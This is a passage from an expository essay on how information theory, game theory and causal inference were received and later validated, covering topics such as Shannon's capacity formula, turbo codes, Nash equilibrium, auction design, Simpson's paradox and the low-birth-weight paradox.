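This formula makes Armstrong's discovery much less mysterious. If the signal is 255 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is 8*W*. With twice the bandwidth, a ratio of only 15 gives the same capacity. The wider band lets in twice as much noise, but the sender still needs less than an eighth of the original power. The vocoder instead saves bandwidth by reducing the amount of information to send. A listener needs only an acceptable imitation of the speaker, and Shannon's theory allowed for this by defining the information rate of a source relative to a chosen standard of fidelity. Engineers had been treating how much information a source produces and how much a channel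 can carry as one question about bandwidth.

### Reviewers and enthusiasts

Not all experts recognised what Shannon had done. Joseph Doob, a leading authority on probability, summarised the paper carefully for *Mathematical Reviews* in 1949 and then remarked that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". The review is available in full in the American Mathematical Society's *Happy Birthday, Claude Shannon* (2016). *Claude Elwood Shannon* (Golomb, Berlekamp and colleagues, 2002) reports that some engineers had the opposite complaint, that the paper, with its 23 theorems, was too mathematical.

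Doob's complaint about rigour was partly justified, because Shannon had outlined some proofs and skipped steps in others. *Mathematical Intentions, Honorable and Otherwise*, a chapter of Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon, quotes the information theorist Sergio Verdú, who said that the paper was weak on "converses", the proofs that nobody can do better than a given limit, but that essentially everything Shannon claimed turned out to be true. Doob came to regret his remark. Shannon was still annoyed by the review almost forty years later and said that Doob hadn't read the paper carefully.

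Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had independently derived the capacity formula for noisy radio channels. He reviewed the book version of Shannon's paper, but after a few introductory remarks he turned to Maxwell's demon and the human brain. Pierce had heard from "competent people" that Wiener assumed he already knew what Shannon had done and so never found out. This is hearsay, though Pierce thought the review was consistent with it.

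Mathematicians accepted Shannon's theory gradually. In 1953 Brockway McMillan published an exposition and partial critique of Shannon's treatment, along with a general theorem suggested by one of Shannon's results. Aleksandr Khinchin published a paper on the subject in the Soviet Union the same year. Pierce described both as early steps towards proofs that would satisfy mathematicians. One central claim of the theory is that almost all long messages from a source have about the probability implied by the source's entropy. The most general version of this claim took more than thirty years to prove.

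The enthusiasts may have been a bigger problem than the sceptics. Soni and Goodman report in *Building a Bandwagon* that the book, with an introduction for general readers by Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, sold 6,000 copies in its first four years. But *S.O. Rice's Contributions to Shannon Theory* (1988), from Bell Laboratories, says that very few engineers understood the theory clearly at first, while many endorsed it in name only or misapplied it. Pierce considered most of the papers on information theory published through 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work, including much of what speakers presented at a London symposium that year.

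One of Pierce's examples was a pair of papers that estimated the information capacity of the ear at 50,000 bits a second and of the eye at 4.3 million. He thought these numbers were unreasonably high. More importantly, Shannon's theory is about choosing a good code for a known source. In the ear and the eye the code is already fixed, and nobody knew the details of the source, so the papers were using Shannon's vocabulary where his theorems were of little use.

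By 1955 the chairman of the radio engineers' group on information theory was asking whether its members should branch out into management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied in March 1956 with a one-page editorial, "The Bandwagon", much of which Soni and Goodman reprint in their chapter *TMI*. He wrote that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", and described its core as a branch of mathematics, a strictly deductive system. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but said that establishing this was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and would take slow work with hypotheses and experiments. His colleague Robert Fano thought the name was partly to blame, because it sounds like a theory of information, when the subject was its transmission.

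### From the theorem to working codes

In 1973 Pierce wrote that communication engineers had hoped to get particular answers by turning a mathematical crank, but that on real and serious problems the crank usually would not turn. He thought some of them had gained "wisdom rather than knowledge". Like the laws of thermodynamics, information theory separated what was possible from what was not. Ingenious people stopped inventing coding schemes that were as impossible as perpetual motion machines, and they learned that nearly error-free transmission over a noisy channel was worth trying for.

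Shannon had warned that following the method of his proof would generally be impractical. Decoding is the hard part, because a receiver that compares the incoming block with every block on the list must make about 2^1,000 comparisons for a 1,000-bit message. Robert Gallager, a contributor to the memorial article by Golomb and colleagues, says Shannon later showed that almost any code would work very well, so the problem was to find one that a machine could decode.

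Engineers measure the remaining gap by how much more signal power a system uses than Shannon's limit requires, in decibels (dB). Each 3 dB roughly doubles the power. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, calculate that a system with no coding needs 7.8 dB more than the limit, or six times the power, to get only one bit in 100,000 wrong. The earliest codes recovered little of this. With simple decoders, a Hamming code with 31-bit blocks saves 0.9 dB, and a code that Marcel Golay published in 1949 saves 2.3 dB. These codes were short, and the decoders lost information by first rounding each received signal to 0 or 1.

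For about two decades most coding theorists used algebra to design codes whose blocks differed from one another in as many places as possible. They found many useful codes but did not get close to capacity. A smaller group followed Shannon's probabilistic approach more directly. In 1963 Gallager invented a class of codes that could have come very close to capacity, but the computers of the time could not run the decoders. In the same memorial article, Andrew Viterbi also blamed the research style of the period, in which people expected to prove theorems about a code before trying it.

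*Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding* (Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima, 1993) made the breakthrough by introducing turbo codes. The sender encodes the message twice with simple encoders, shuffling the bits before the second encoding. The receiver has two decoders, one for each version. Each decoder estimates how likely every bit is to be a 1 and passes its estimates to the other, which uses them to improve its own. After several rounds the two usually agree.

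According to IEEE's *Turbo Codes*, the code came within 0.5 dB of the limit at an error rate of one in 100,000, and many experts initially doubted the result. Perez, Seghers and Costello put the gap at 0.7 dB. Both figures are reasonable, because the limit depends on which signals the sender may use. The code needed 0.7 dB on the usual scale, where the limit is 0 dB for a code that sends one message bit per two transmitted bits. That limit rises by almost 0.2 dB if the sender may use only two signal levels, as this one did. In either case, the code used less than 20% more power than the minimum. The original paper omitted details that others needed to reproduce it, but *Turbo Codes for Deep-Space Communications* (Divsalar and Pollara, 1995) supplied them and confirmed the result.

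Engineers then returned to Gallager's codes, and Golomb and colleagues report that by 2002 some systems operated within 0.005 dB of the limit. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) describes how turbo codes became standard in 3G and 4G mobile networks. In 1973 Pierce had expected error-correcting codes to be most useful in rare special cases such as transmissions from spacecraft, which proved too pessimistic. But his broader verdict holds up fairly well. Engineers knew from Shannon's 1948 theorem how much they could improve, but achieving most of that improvement took 45 years and other people's ingenuity.

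### What a reader could have known in 1950

The best early evidence was in Shannon's paper itself. A reader in 1950 could follow its argument that no code beats capacity, and its explanation of why subtracting the number of wrong digits from the number sent gives the wrong rate. There was also some independent agreement. Besides Wiener, William Tuller published his own justification of the formula for noisy radio channels in 1949, and *Evaluation of transmission efficiency according to Hartley's expression of information content* (1948) extended Hartley's measure to allow for noise. This agreement was narrower than the agreement about computability, because Wiener and Tuller supported one formula and not the whole framework. In 1950 Stephen Rice of Bell Laboratories calculated that the error probability of random codes can fall exponentially as the codes get longer. His result made the prospect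 of reliable communication more concrete, though random codes were still impractical.

There was much less evidence of reuse. Richard Hamming developed his error-correcting codes because relay computers kept making mistakes, not to apply the theory, although the codes look like an early application of it. The most impressive application was Shannon's own work on secret codes. In a 1949 paper he proved that a cipher can be perfectly secure against an opponent with unlimited computing power only if the secret key contains at least as many bits as the information in the message. The designers of the US Data Encryption Standard drew on principles from the same paper in 1977.

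Other people's applications came later. In the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently defined the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest program that makes a Turing machine print it. Their definition uses no probabilities, but it turned out to be a close counterpart of entropy. This is perhaps better evidence of convergence than anything available in 1950, because the definition came from the study of computation rather than communication.

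In 1956 John Kelly, a colleague of Shannon's, had applied capacity to gambling. Suppose a gambler receives tips on even-money bets through the channel that flips 11% of bits, so that 89% of the tips are right. Kelly's best strategy is to stake 78% of the gambler's money on every tip. In the long run the money then grows by half a doubling per bet, which equals the channel's capacity of 0.5 bits. The mathematician Edward Thorp used Kelly's method for blackjack and later in the stock market, but finance scholars at the leading business schools remained sceptical for decades.

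## Game theory, 1928–2020: early praise, disappointment and later use

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the others choose, as in a card game or a price war. Like information theory, it attracted enthusiasts who expected too much of it, and by 1957 many of them were disappointed. Economists took it up again in the late 1970s and now treat it as one of their basic tools, although it still often fails to predict what people do.

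### Outguessing an opponent

In a football penalty, the goalkeeper has to pick a side at about the moment the kicker does. For *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 professional penalties. Kicks scored about this often, in per cent, depending on whether each player chose the kicker's weaker or stronger side:

| | Keeper dives to weaker side | Keeper dives to stronger side |
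| --- | --- | --- |
| Shot to weaker side | 58 | 95 |
| Shot to stronger side | 93 | 70 |

This game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. A kicker who always shoots to the stronger side will score only 70% of the time once keepers notice, and one who always shoots to the weaker side will do worse. A keeper who always dives to the same side will concede at least 93% of the time. Where the scoring rate falls between 70% and 93% seems to depend on who outguesses whom. The kicker should shoot to the weaker side if the keeper expects the stronger one, but to the stronger side if the keeper anticipates that switch, and so on without end.

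Choosing at random closes the gap. Suppose the kicker shoots to the weaker side with probability *p*. The scoring rate is 58*p* + 93(1 − *p*) if the keeper dives to that side, and 95*p* + 70(1 − *p*) if the keeper dives to the other. The two rates are equal when *p* = 23/60, or about 38%, and the kicker then scores 79.6% of the time whatever the keeper does. Similarly, a keeper who dives to the weaker side 42% of the time concedes 79.6% whatever the kicker does. Neither loses anything if the other learns these percentages, so neither has to keep guessing what the other will do.

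In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which applies to zero-sum games between two players who each have finitely many strategies. If both players may choose at random, the most that one can guarantee equals the least the other can hold that player to. The theorem covers long games as well as single moves, because von Neumann defined a strategy as a complete plan for every situation that might arise.

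The theorem also changed how people thought about bluffing in poker, which had seemed to be a matter of psychology. In *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, Shubik (1992) recalls a magazine article of the time that pointed out that even players with no emotions would bluff on some percentage of hands, because bluffing is part of the best random strategy.

### The book of 1944 and Nash's alternative

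Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out a much larger theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Reviewers were impressed. Arthur Copeland (1945), reviewing the book for mathematicians, thought posterity might count it among "the major scientific achievements" of the half-century, and certainly would if it had made economics an exact science. Princeton University Press had been less confident, and demanded a $4,000 subsidy before it would publish the book.

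The book's theory of games with three or more players was about coalitions. Suppose three people divide a dollar by majority vote. One "solution" in the book's sense is a set of three divisions, each giving 50 cents to two of the people and nothing to the third. There are also infinitely many solutions in which one person gets a fixed small amount and the other two divide the rest in any way they like. Copeland found this second kind unnatural. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could not prove that every game has a solution, and wrote that their theory would need fundamental change if some games had none. William Lucas published a game with no solution in 1968.

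John Nash, a 21-year-old graduate student at Princeton, took a different approach in a one-page paper of 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players can randomize. His proof matches each list of strategies with the lists that are best replies to it, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list is a best reply to itself. The penalty percentages above are an example, since minimax is the special case for two players with opposed interests.

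Antoine Augustin Cournot had used the same reasoning in 1838 for firms choosing how much to produce. Critics objected that a firm would be foolish to treat its rival's output as fixed, since the rival would respond. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, explains that von Neumann's definition of a strategy resolves this objection, because each firm's strategy is a plan that already includes its responses to the other. The firms choose these plans independently, even if their later outputs depend on each other.

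Few economists cared at first. Shubik, then a student at Princeton, remembers that Jacob Viner liked to say that a theory unable to solve chess could hardly help with economic life, which is much more complex. Von Neumann told Shubik, probably in 1952, that he did not particularly like Nash's solution and thought a theory of coalitions made more social sense. Giocoli (2004) reports in *Nash Equilibrium* that Nash's paper received only 63 citations from 1966 to 1983.

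### One hundred plays at RAND

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, tested Nash's idea in January 1950. According to Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, they chose a game that they expected to be hard on the theory, and had one pair of people play it 100 times. The payoffs, in cents, with Row's first, were:

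| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Row gets 1 cent instead of ½, or 0 instead of −1, and Column gets 2 instead of 1, or ½ instead of −1. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, although each would get half a cent more if both cooperated. Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name.

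Repeating the game does not change the prediction. On play 100 nobody can retaliate, so both players should defect. But then cooperating on play 99 cannot earn anything later, so they should defect on that play too, and the same argument applies to every earlier play.

The players, the economist Armen Alchian (Row) and the mathematician John Williams (Column), mostly cooperated instead. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. They both cooperated on 60 plays and both defected on only 14. Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65, compared with predicted earnings of nothing for Alchian and 50 cents for Williams. Alchian sometimes defected because Williams was earning more. Williams punished him for it and wrote "The stinker" in his log. They both cooperated from play 83 to play 98, then Alchian defected on play 99 and both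 defected on play 100.

Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not generally play equilibrium strategies and tend to split the difference instead. Nash replied that they had tested one long game rather than 100 short ones. In the long game, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for ever is very nearly an equilibrium for both players, and it is an exact one if nobody knows when the game will end. Nash proposed changing opponents on every play and hiding the results until the end. He also thought the two players had been strikingly inefficient, and wrote that "one would have thought them more rational."

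Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their own interpretation. A single pair of players could not settle the question, but the definitions let both sides say exactly where they disagreed and which experiment would help. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, was still trying to explain why cooperation varied so much across later experiments, and attributed most of the variation to differences in technique.

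### The verdict of 1957

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in *Games and Decisions* (1957) that many social scientists had become disillusioned with game theory. They recalled a naive feeling that it would solve innumerable problems in sociology and economics, or at least make them solvable within a few years. A year earlier, Shannon had warned against similar enthusiasm for information theory.

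They also complained that most games have too many Nash equilibria. Thomas Schelling asked people to imagine that they and a partner would each claim part of $100 without talking to each other. Both would get what they claimed if the claims totaled $100 or less, and nothing otherwise. Any two claims that total exactly $100 are in equilibrium, including $1 and $99. In Schelling's informal trial, 36 of 40 people claimed $50, and Nash's definition doesn't explain why. Luce and Raiffa concluded that the notion of equilibrium "does not serve in general as a guide to action" (quoted in Giocoli, 2008, *Three alternative (?) stories on the late 20th-century rise of game theory*).

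This complaint was sound, and nobody has fully answered it. But their book was also the standard introduction to the subject for two decades, and Schelling first became fascinated by game theory when he read it.

### Threats, secrets and animals

The revival began with repairs to Nash's definition. Suppose a shop threatens a ruinous price war if a competitor opens next door. If the competitor believes this and stays away, the result is an equilibrium, because the shop never has to carry out its threat. But if the competitor did open, the shop would do better to share the market. In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed counting only equilibria in which every part of a plan would still be worth carrying out if the time came.

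Economists then proposed many further refinements, hoping to find one that would solve every game. Giocoli notes that these refinements often relied on ad hoc criteria, and that even the most sophisticated one leaves many games with several equilibria. Selten's idea lasted because it identified a mistake people were making about threats.

In 1967–68 John Harsanyi proposed a way to model games in which players have private information. A firm that does not know its rival's costs needs a belief about them, the rival needs a belief about that belief, and so on. Harsanyi imagined that chance first draws each player's private information from probabilities that everybody knows, and that each player then sees only their own part. All the beliefs about beliefs follow from this single set of probabilities, and Nash's definition of equilibrium applies to the enlarged game. Myerson has argued that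 this let economists recognise auctions, insurance and the used-car market as versions of one problem, so that a result about any of them could help with the rest.

It also led to a new explanation of what Alchian and Williams had done. In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson assumed that each player sees a small chance that the other just copies their opponent's last move. Then even a selfish player should cooperate for most of a long game, to keep the other cooperating, and defect only near the end. Alchian and Williams played much like this in 1950, but the four economists knew that before they built the model. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that replacing the copying player with other unusual types can produce almost any pattern of play.

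Biologists found a use for equilibrium that did not require the players to reason. Animals of the same species often fight with restraint. Some snakes, for instance, wrestle without using their fangs. A common explanation was that restraint is good for the species, but selection generally favours whatever helps an individual's descendants, so unrestrained fighting ought to spread. John Maynard Smith and George Price resolved this puzzle in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), using computer simulations of contests between five strategies.

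A later, simpler version has two strategies. Hawks fight until one is injured, and doves retreat from hawks. Suppose the prize is worth 2 extra offspring and an injury means 8 fewer. Two hawks average (2 − 8)/2 = −3 each, two doves average 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. If a quarter of the population are hawks, a hawk averages ¼ × (−3) + ¾ × 2 = 0.75 and a dove averages ¾ × 1 = 0.75, so neither type spreads. With more hawks than that, doves do better. Restraint survives because it benefits the individual, and natural selection reaches this mixture, a Nash equilibrium, without anybody choosing it.

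Nash had seen this possibility. According to Giocoli, a section of Nash's 1950 thesis describes large populations that learn from experience which strategies do well, without understanding the game, and settle into equilibrium. The version published in 1951 omits this section. Perfect reasoning, learning and selection therefore all lead to the same definition. This is a kind of convergence, but a weaker one than the agreement about computability, because Maynard Smith already knew game theory and borrowed from it.

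### Selling the airwaves

Game theory has had its clearest practical use in auctions. In a sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins. The winner pays their own bid if the auction is first-price, or the second-highest bid if it is second-price. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that, in simple cases, the seller earns the same amount on average from both.

In one example, two bidders value the item at amounts drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each knows only their own value and wants to maximise their average profit.

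- In the second-price auction, a bid affects whether its bidder wins but not what they pay, so each should bid exactly their value. The seller receives the lower value. Two random points cut the line from 0 to 1 into three pieces of equal average length, so the lower value averages 1/3.
- In the first-price auction, suppose the other bidder always bids half their value. A bid of *b* (up to ½) then wins whenever the other's value is below 2*b*, which has probability 2*b*. A bidder with value *v* makes an average profit of 2*b*(*v* − *b*), which is largest at *b* = *v*/2. Bidding half is therefore the best reply to bidding half. The seller receives half the higher value, which averages ½ × 2/3 = 1/3.

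Bidders hold back in the other auction, and this exactly offsets the apparent gift. In laboratory experiments, people tend to bid more than the calculation predicts in both kinds of auction, so the equality is only approximate in practice. Still, the calculation corrects the easy mistake of comparing the two rules as if people would bid the same under both.

The US Federal Communications Commission needed such advice when Congress told it in 1993 to auction radio licences, which it had been giving away through hearings and lotteries. Bidding for several related licences is far harder than bidding for one item, because a phone company may want the Chicago licence only if it can also get the Milwaukee one. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee, who advised telephone companies, proposed selling all the licences at the same time in rounds of open bidding that would end only when nobody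 wanted to raise any bid.

Theory supplied the main arguments for this. Open bidding shows bidders what others think a licence is worth, so they worry less about winning only because they overestimated it the most. Another rule barred anyone who sat out early rounds from bidding later, because otherwise everyone would have had a reason to wait. But no theorem covered the whole design, and nobody could calculate its equilibrium. Charles Plott's laboratory at Caltech ran trial auctions with paid bidders to see whether the rules worked, and helped check the software. McAfee and John McMillan, another adviser, concluded in 1996 that the theory had been valuable mostly for developing intuition, and that simple models of one effect at a time had helped more than elaborate ones.

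The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten paging licences for $617 million, and a larger one that began that December sold 99 mobile-phone licences for about $7 billion. The design had weaknesses. In a later auction, one company ended its bids with the number of a licence it wanted, to warn a rival to stop competing for it. Other countries copied the format, and Milgrom and Wilson won the Nobel prize in economics in 2020.

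### Where the predictions fail and where they hold

The best-known failure of game theory's predictions comes from experiments on the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer almost nothing. Werner Güth and colleagues first ran the experiment in 1982. In 2004, Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues reviewed many later experiments and found that the average offer was 40% of the sum. Responders often refuse small offers. A defender can say that these people also care about fairness, in which case their behaviour can still be an equilibrium. But then the theory can't predict what people will do until someone finds out what they care about.

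In the centipede game, two players alternate, and each either takes the larger part of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. Reasoning backwards from the last move implies that the first player should take at once. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found in 1992 that this happened in only 37 of 662 games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij later reported that chess grandmasters took at once. Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff repeated the test in 2011 and found that chess players hardly ever took at once.

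Minimax predicts the play of experts much better. It predicted that Palacios-Huerta's kickers would choose their weaker side 38% of the time, and they did so 40% of the time. The keepers chose that side 42% of the time, as predicted. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that tennis professionals at top tournaments won about equally often whichever side they served to, as the theory requires, though they switched sides too often for their serves to be truly random.

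Poker programs apply the theory directly. Many play against themselves billions of times and gradually shift towards the actions that would have done better. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of their strategies approaches equilibrium. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used this approach to compute a strategy for one two-player form of poker that was so close to perfect that a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish it from a perfect one. In 2017 another program, Libratus, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of a harder form.

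These successes are all in zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy protects its user whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma or the centipede game, a person who expects others to depart from equilibrium may earn more by departing too. Practice and high stakes also help, but I don't expect them to be enough when the best move depends on trusting the other player to reason the same way.

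### Rubinstein's objection

Ariel Rubinstein, co-author of a standard textbook on game theory, denies that the subject is for prediction or advice. He has compared its models to fables, which can teach something about life without predicting it. In an interview quoted by Bellemare, he said that he "categorically cannot see any case where game theory could be helpful". Yet in his essay *Modeling* he called Nash equilibrium "indispensable". The two remarks are compatible if the concept is needed for thinking clearly about interaction but not for predicting what will happen.

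Myerson defends the theory on more practical grounds, as a way to find flaws in institutions. If a set of rules works badly even when everyone understands it and pursues their own interests sensibly, then the rules need changing, and educating people will not help. This is a good reason to study equilibria even though people often depart from them. But rules that work for perfect reasoners may still fail with ordinary people, so the trial auctions at Caltech were worth running.

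Another reply is that game theory's propositions are supposed to be tautologies, like the theorems of mathematics. Syll quotes this position in *Game Theory* and objects that we could then learn little about the real world from the theory. Defenders also risk shifting between this claim and the claim that the theory is predictive. Dobuzinskis points out that the pioneers did argue for the theory's predictive power, so anyone who now says that it was never meant to predict is defending a more modest claim than the pioneers made.

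Of the five tests, game theory does best on reuse. Biologists, auction designers and poker programmers have all used it to solve problems that Nash did not have in mind, and alignment researchers have applied it to games between a human and a machine. It also dissolved real puzzles about bluffing, empty threats and restrained fighting. A reader in 1957 could have seen the answer to the bluffing puzzle but little of the reuse, so Luce and Raiffa's disappointment was reasonable given the evidence they had. Von Neumann preferred his theory of coalitions to Nash's equilibrium, but most later applications used the equilibrium.

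A field can therefore gain a lot from a formalism that predicts poorly, if its failures show which assumption was wrong. The ultimatum game's failures do, because the game isolates the assumption that people care only about their own money. Repeated games are more worrying. Under a group of results known as the folk theorem, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium if patient players expect to meet indefinitely and each gets more than the others could hold them to. Crooked Timber's *What's wrong with game theory* (2005) cites this as a reason to expect insight from the theory but few definite predictions. Someone who explains a case of cooperation as an equilibrium of a repeated game has shown that self-interested people can cooperate, but not why they did so when other behaviour would also have been an equilibrium.

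## Causal inference, 1921–2026: paradoxes explained and estimates checked against trials

Researchers who study causes can sometimes check their conclusions independently, which an economist who explains cooperation as an equilibrium often cannot do. For example, if researchers calculate from medical records that a drug prevents strokes, a randomised trial can measure the same effect by giving the drug to patients chosen by chance.

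Causal inference is the study of when such calculations work. For much of the twentieth century, statisticians had no agreed notation to distinguish "patients who took the drug had fewer strokes" from "the drug prevented strokes". Several famous puzzles came from confusing the two.

### Wright's guinea pigs

The geneticist Sewall Wright wanted to know how much of the variation in guinea pigs' coat patterns came from heredity. He couldn't work this out from correlations alone, because littermates share both genes and a womb. In 1920 he published a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. *Cause and Correlation in Biology* (2016) notes that the diagram used drawings of the coats in place of variable names. He set out the general method, known as path analysis, in a 1921 paper.

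Each arrow has a number, the path coefficient, whose square is the share of the effect's variation that comes from that cause. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, works through the example. A guinea pig's pattern depends on heredity (*h*), the environment that littermates share before birth (*e*) and irregularities in development (*d*). These causes are independent and account for everything, so

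*h*² + *e*² + *d*² = 1.

Wright's other rule was that the correlation between two variables is a sum over the paths that connect them, each contributing the product of its coefficients. Littermates are connected through their father, their mother and their shared environment. With random mating, Mendel's laws imply that each parent's path contributes *h*²/4, so the correlation between littermates is *h*²/2 + *e*². Only one genetic path connects a parent to its offspring, so their correlation is *h*²/2. Measuring both correlations therefore gives all three shares. Wright attributed 42.2% of the variation to heredity and 57.5% to irregular development, which left almost nothing for the environment.

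Wright based the arrows on what he already knew about inheritance, and he never claimed that he could derive them from correlations. Henry Niles, a follower of the dominant statistician of the time, Karl Pearson, attacked the method anyway in 1922 and 1923. Pearson held that causation was only perfect correlation. *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* (Denis and Legerski, 2006) describes the debate as intense and somewhat malicious. But Dong found that most statisticians ignored Wright and that few responded even to criticize him. The diagrams were unfamiliar, and nobody had rigorously proved what they could do.

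Social scientists rediscovered path analysis in the 1960s. Denis and Legerski think its users should stop connecting it with causation, because the arithmetic is the same whether or not the arrows are true. They are right about the arithmetic, but without the causal reading the coefficients would not help anyone decide what to change.

### Potential outcomes and the do-operator

Jerzy Neyman introduced a different notation for field experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to studies without randomisation in 1974. Each patient has two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) with the treatment and *Y*(0) without it. The effect on that patient is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), which nobody can observe, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't.

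Average effects are easier to estimate than individual ones. A randomised trial assigns treatment at random, so the difference between the two groups' average outcomes is a fair estimate of the average effect. Without randomisation, researchers usually assume "unconfoundedness", which means that among patients who are alike in certain measured ways, such as age and earlier illnesses, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. They can then compare similar patients and average the results.

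The computer scientist Judea Pearl returned to diagrams in 1995. A causal graph has arrows from causes to effects and no loops. It represents a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes and chance. Unlike Wright's, these equations can have any form.

Pearl's main addition was the do-operator. *P*(*Y* | *do*(*X* = *x*)) is the distribution *Y* would have if someone set *X* to *x* in every case, whereas *P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*) is the distribution of *Y* among the cases where *X* happens to equal *x*. Calculating the first means deleting all the arrows into *X*, fixing *X* at *x* and leaving the other equations unchanged. For example, a low barometer reading is a sign of rain, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain, because the push breaks the arrow from air pressure to the needle without changing the weather.

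The two notations express the same basic quantity, since *P*(*Y* | *do*(*X* = *x*)) is the distribution of the potential outcome *Y*(*x*). The economist Guido Imbens, who prefers potential outcomes, calls the difference at this stage "relatively minor" (Imbens, 2019, *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*). He also points out that Jan Tinbergen had distinguished setting a value from observing it in 1930, when he separated the demand at "any imaginable price" from the quantity people bought. People working on crops, markets and computer science all needed this distinction.

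Pearl's definition of a causal effect also has an argument from axioms behind it, like the one Gödel wanted for computability. *Causality* (2018), a paper in decision theory, starts from axioms about a decision maker's preferences. It proves that Pearl's definition is the only one for which two of his rules of calculation are enough to derive every causal effect that the data determine.

### Kidney stones and Simpson's paradox

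In 1986 a British team compared open surgery for kidney stones with a newer operation through a small puncture. Their success rates are now a standard example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when one divides the data into groups:

| | Open surgery | Puncture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
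| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Surgery did better for both small and large stones but worse overall, because large stones are harder to treat and most of them were treated surgically. Only 87 of the 350 surgical patients had small stones, compared with 270 of the 350 other patients.

The pooled rates answer the question of how often patients who had each operation recovered. A patient choosing between the operations wants to know what would happen if everyone had surgery, or if everyone had the puncture. If stone size is the only thing that affects both the choice of operation and the result, this is

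*P*(success | *do*(surgery)) = Σ *P*(success | surgery, size) · *P*(size),

where the sum runs over the two sizes. It weights each group by its share of all 700 patients, of whom 51% had small stones. Surgery would then succeed in 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0%, or about 83% of cases, and the puncture in 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8%, or about 78%. The adjusted rates favour surgery.

Dividing the data is sometimes a mistake. Suppose the same table described two drugs, its rows were patients with low and high blood pressure a week *after* treatment, and chance had decided who got which drug. The second drug then left 270 of its 350 patients with low blood pressure, and the first only 87. Lowering blood pressure is part of how the second drug works, so comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave out that benefit. The pooled rates would be the right ones to compare, and the second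 drug would be the better choice.

Every number is the same in both stories, so no statistical test of the data can decide between them. The stories differ in their causal graphs, where an arrow runs from stone size to treatment, but from treatment to blood pressure. In 1951, Edward Simpson gave one set of numbers two interpretations and thought it sensible to pool the data in one case and divide it in the other, but he gave no general rule for telling the cases apart.

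Pearl's back-door criterion is such a rule. A back-door path from *X* to *Y* is any chain of arrows between them that starts with an arrow into *X*. The other arrows can point either way. To find the effect of *X* on *Y*, it is enough to adjust for a set of variables that blocks every back-door path and includes no effects of *X*. Adjusting for a variable on a path normally blocks the path. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into. A collider already blocks the path, and adjusting for it or for one of its effects opens the path.

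This is a very clear case of problem dissolution. Once the arrows are drawn, the reversal is no longer puzzling. People can still disagree about which arrows to draw. If surgeons also sent them older patients, the 83% figure would be wrong too.

### Why smokers' small babies survived more often

In the 1960s Jacob Yerushalmy noticed that low-birth-weight babies died less often if their mothers smoked. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* reports that the pattern reversed above about 3,000 grams, and that smokers' babies died more often overall. According to *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death*, such results led some people to doubt that smoking was harmful.

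Sonia Hernández-Díaz and colleagues explained the paradox with a graph in 2006. Birth weight is a collider because both smoking and other causes, such as malnutrition and birth defects, lower it. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* explains that if a baby is small and its mother did not smoke, something else made it small, and that cause may be much more dangerous than smoking.

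An invented example shows that this can be enough. Suppose that 10,100 smokers and 10,100 non-smokers each have a baby, and that 100 babies in each group have a defect that always makes them small. Among the other 10,000 babies in each group, 900 of the smokers' and 400 of the non-smokers' are small. The risk of death is 20% with the defect and 1% without it, and having a mother who smokes adds one percentage point to either risk. Then 39 of the smokers' 1,000 small babies die (3.9%), compared with 24 of the non-smokers' 500 (4.8%). Smoking raises the risk for every baby exposed to it, but the non-smokers' small babies still die at a higher rate because a fifth of them have the defect, compared with a tenth of the smokers' small babies.

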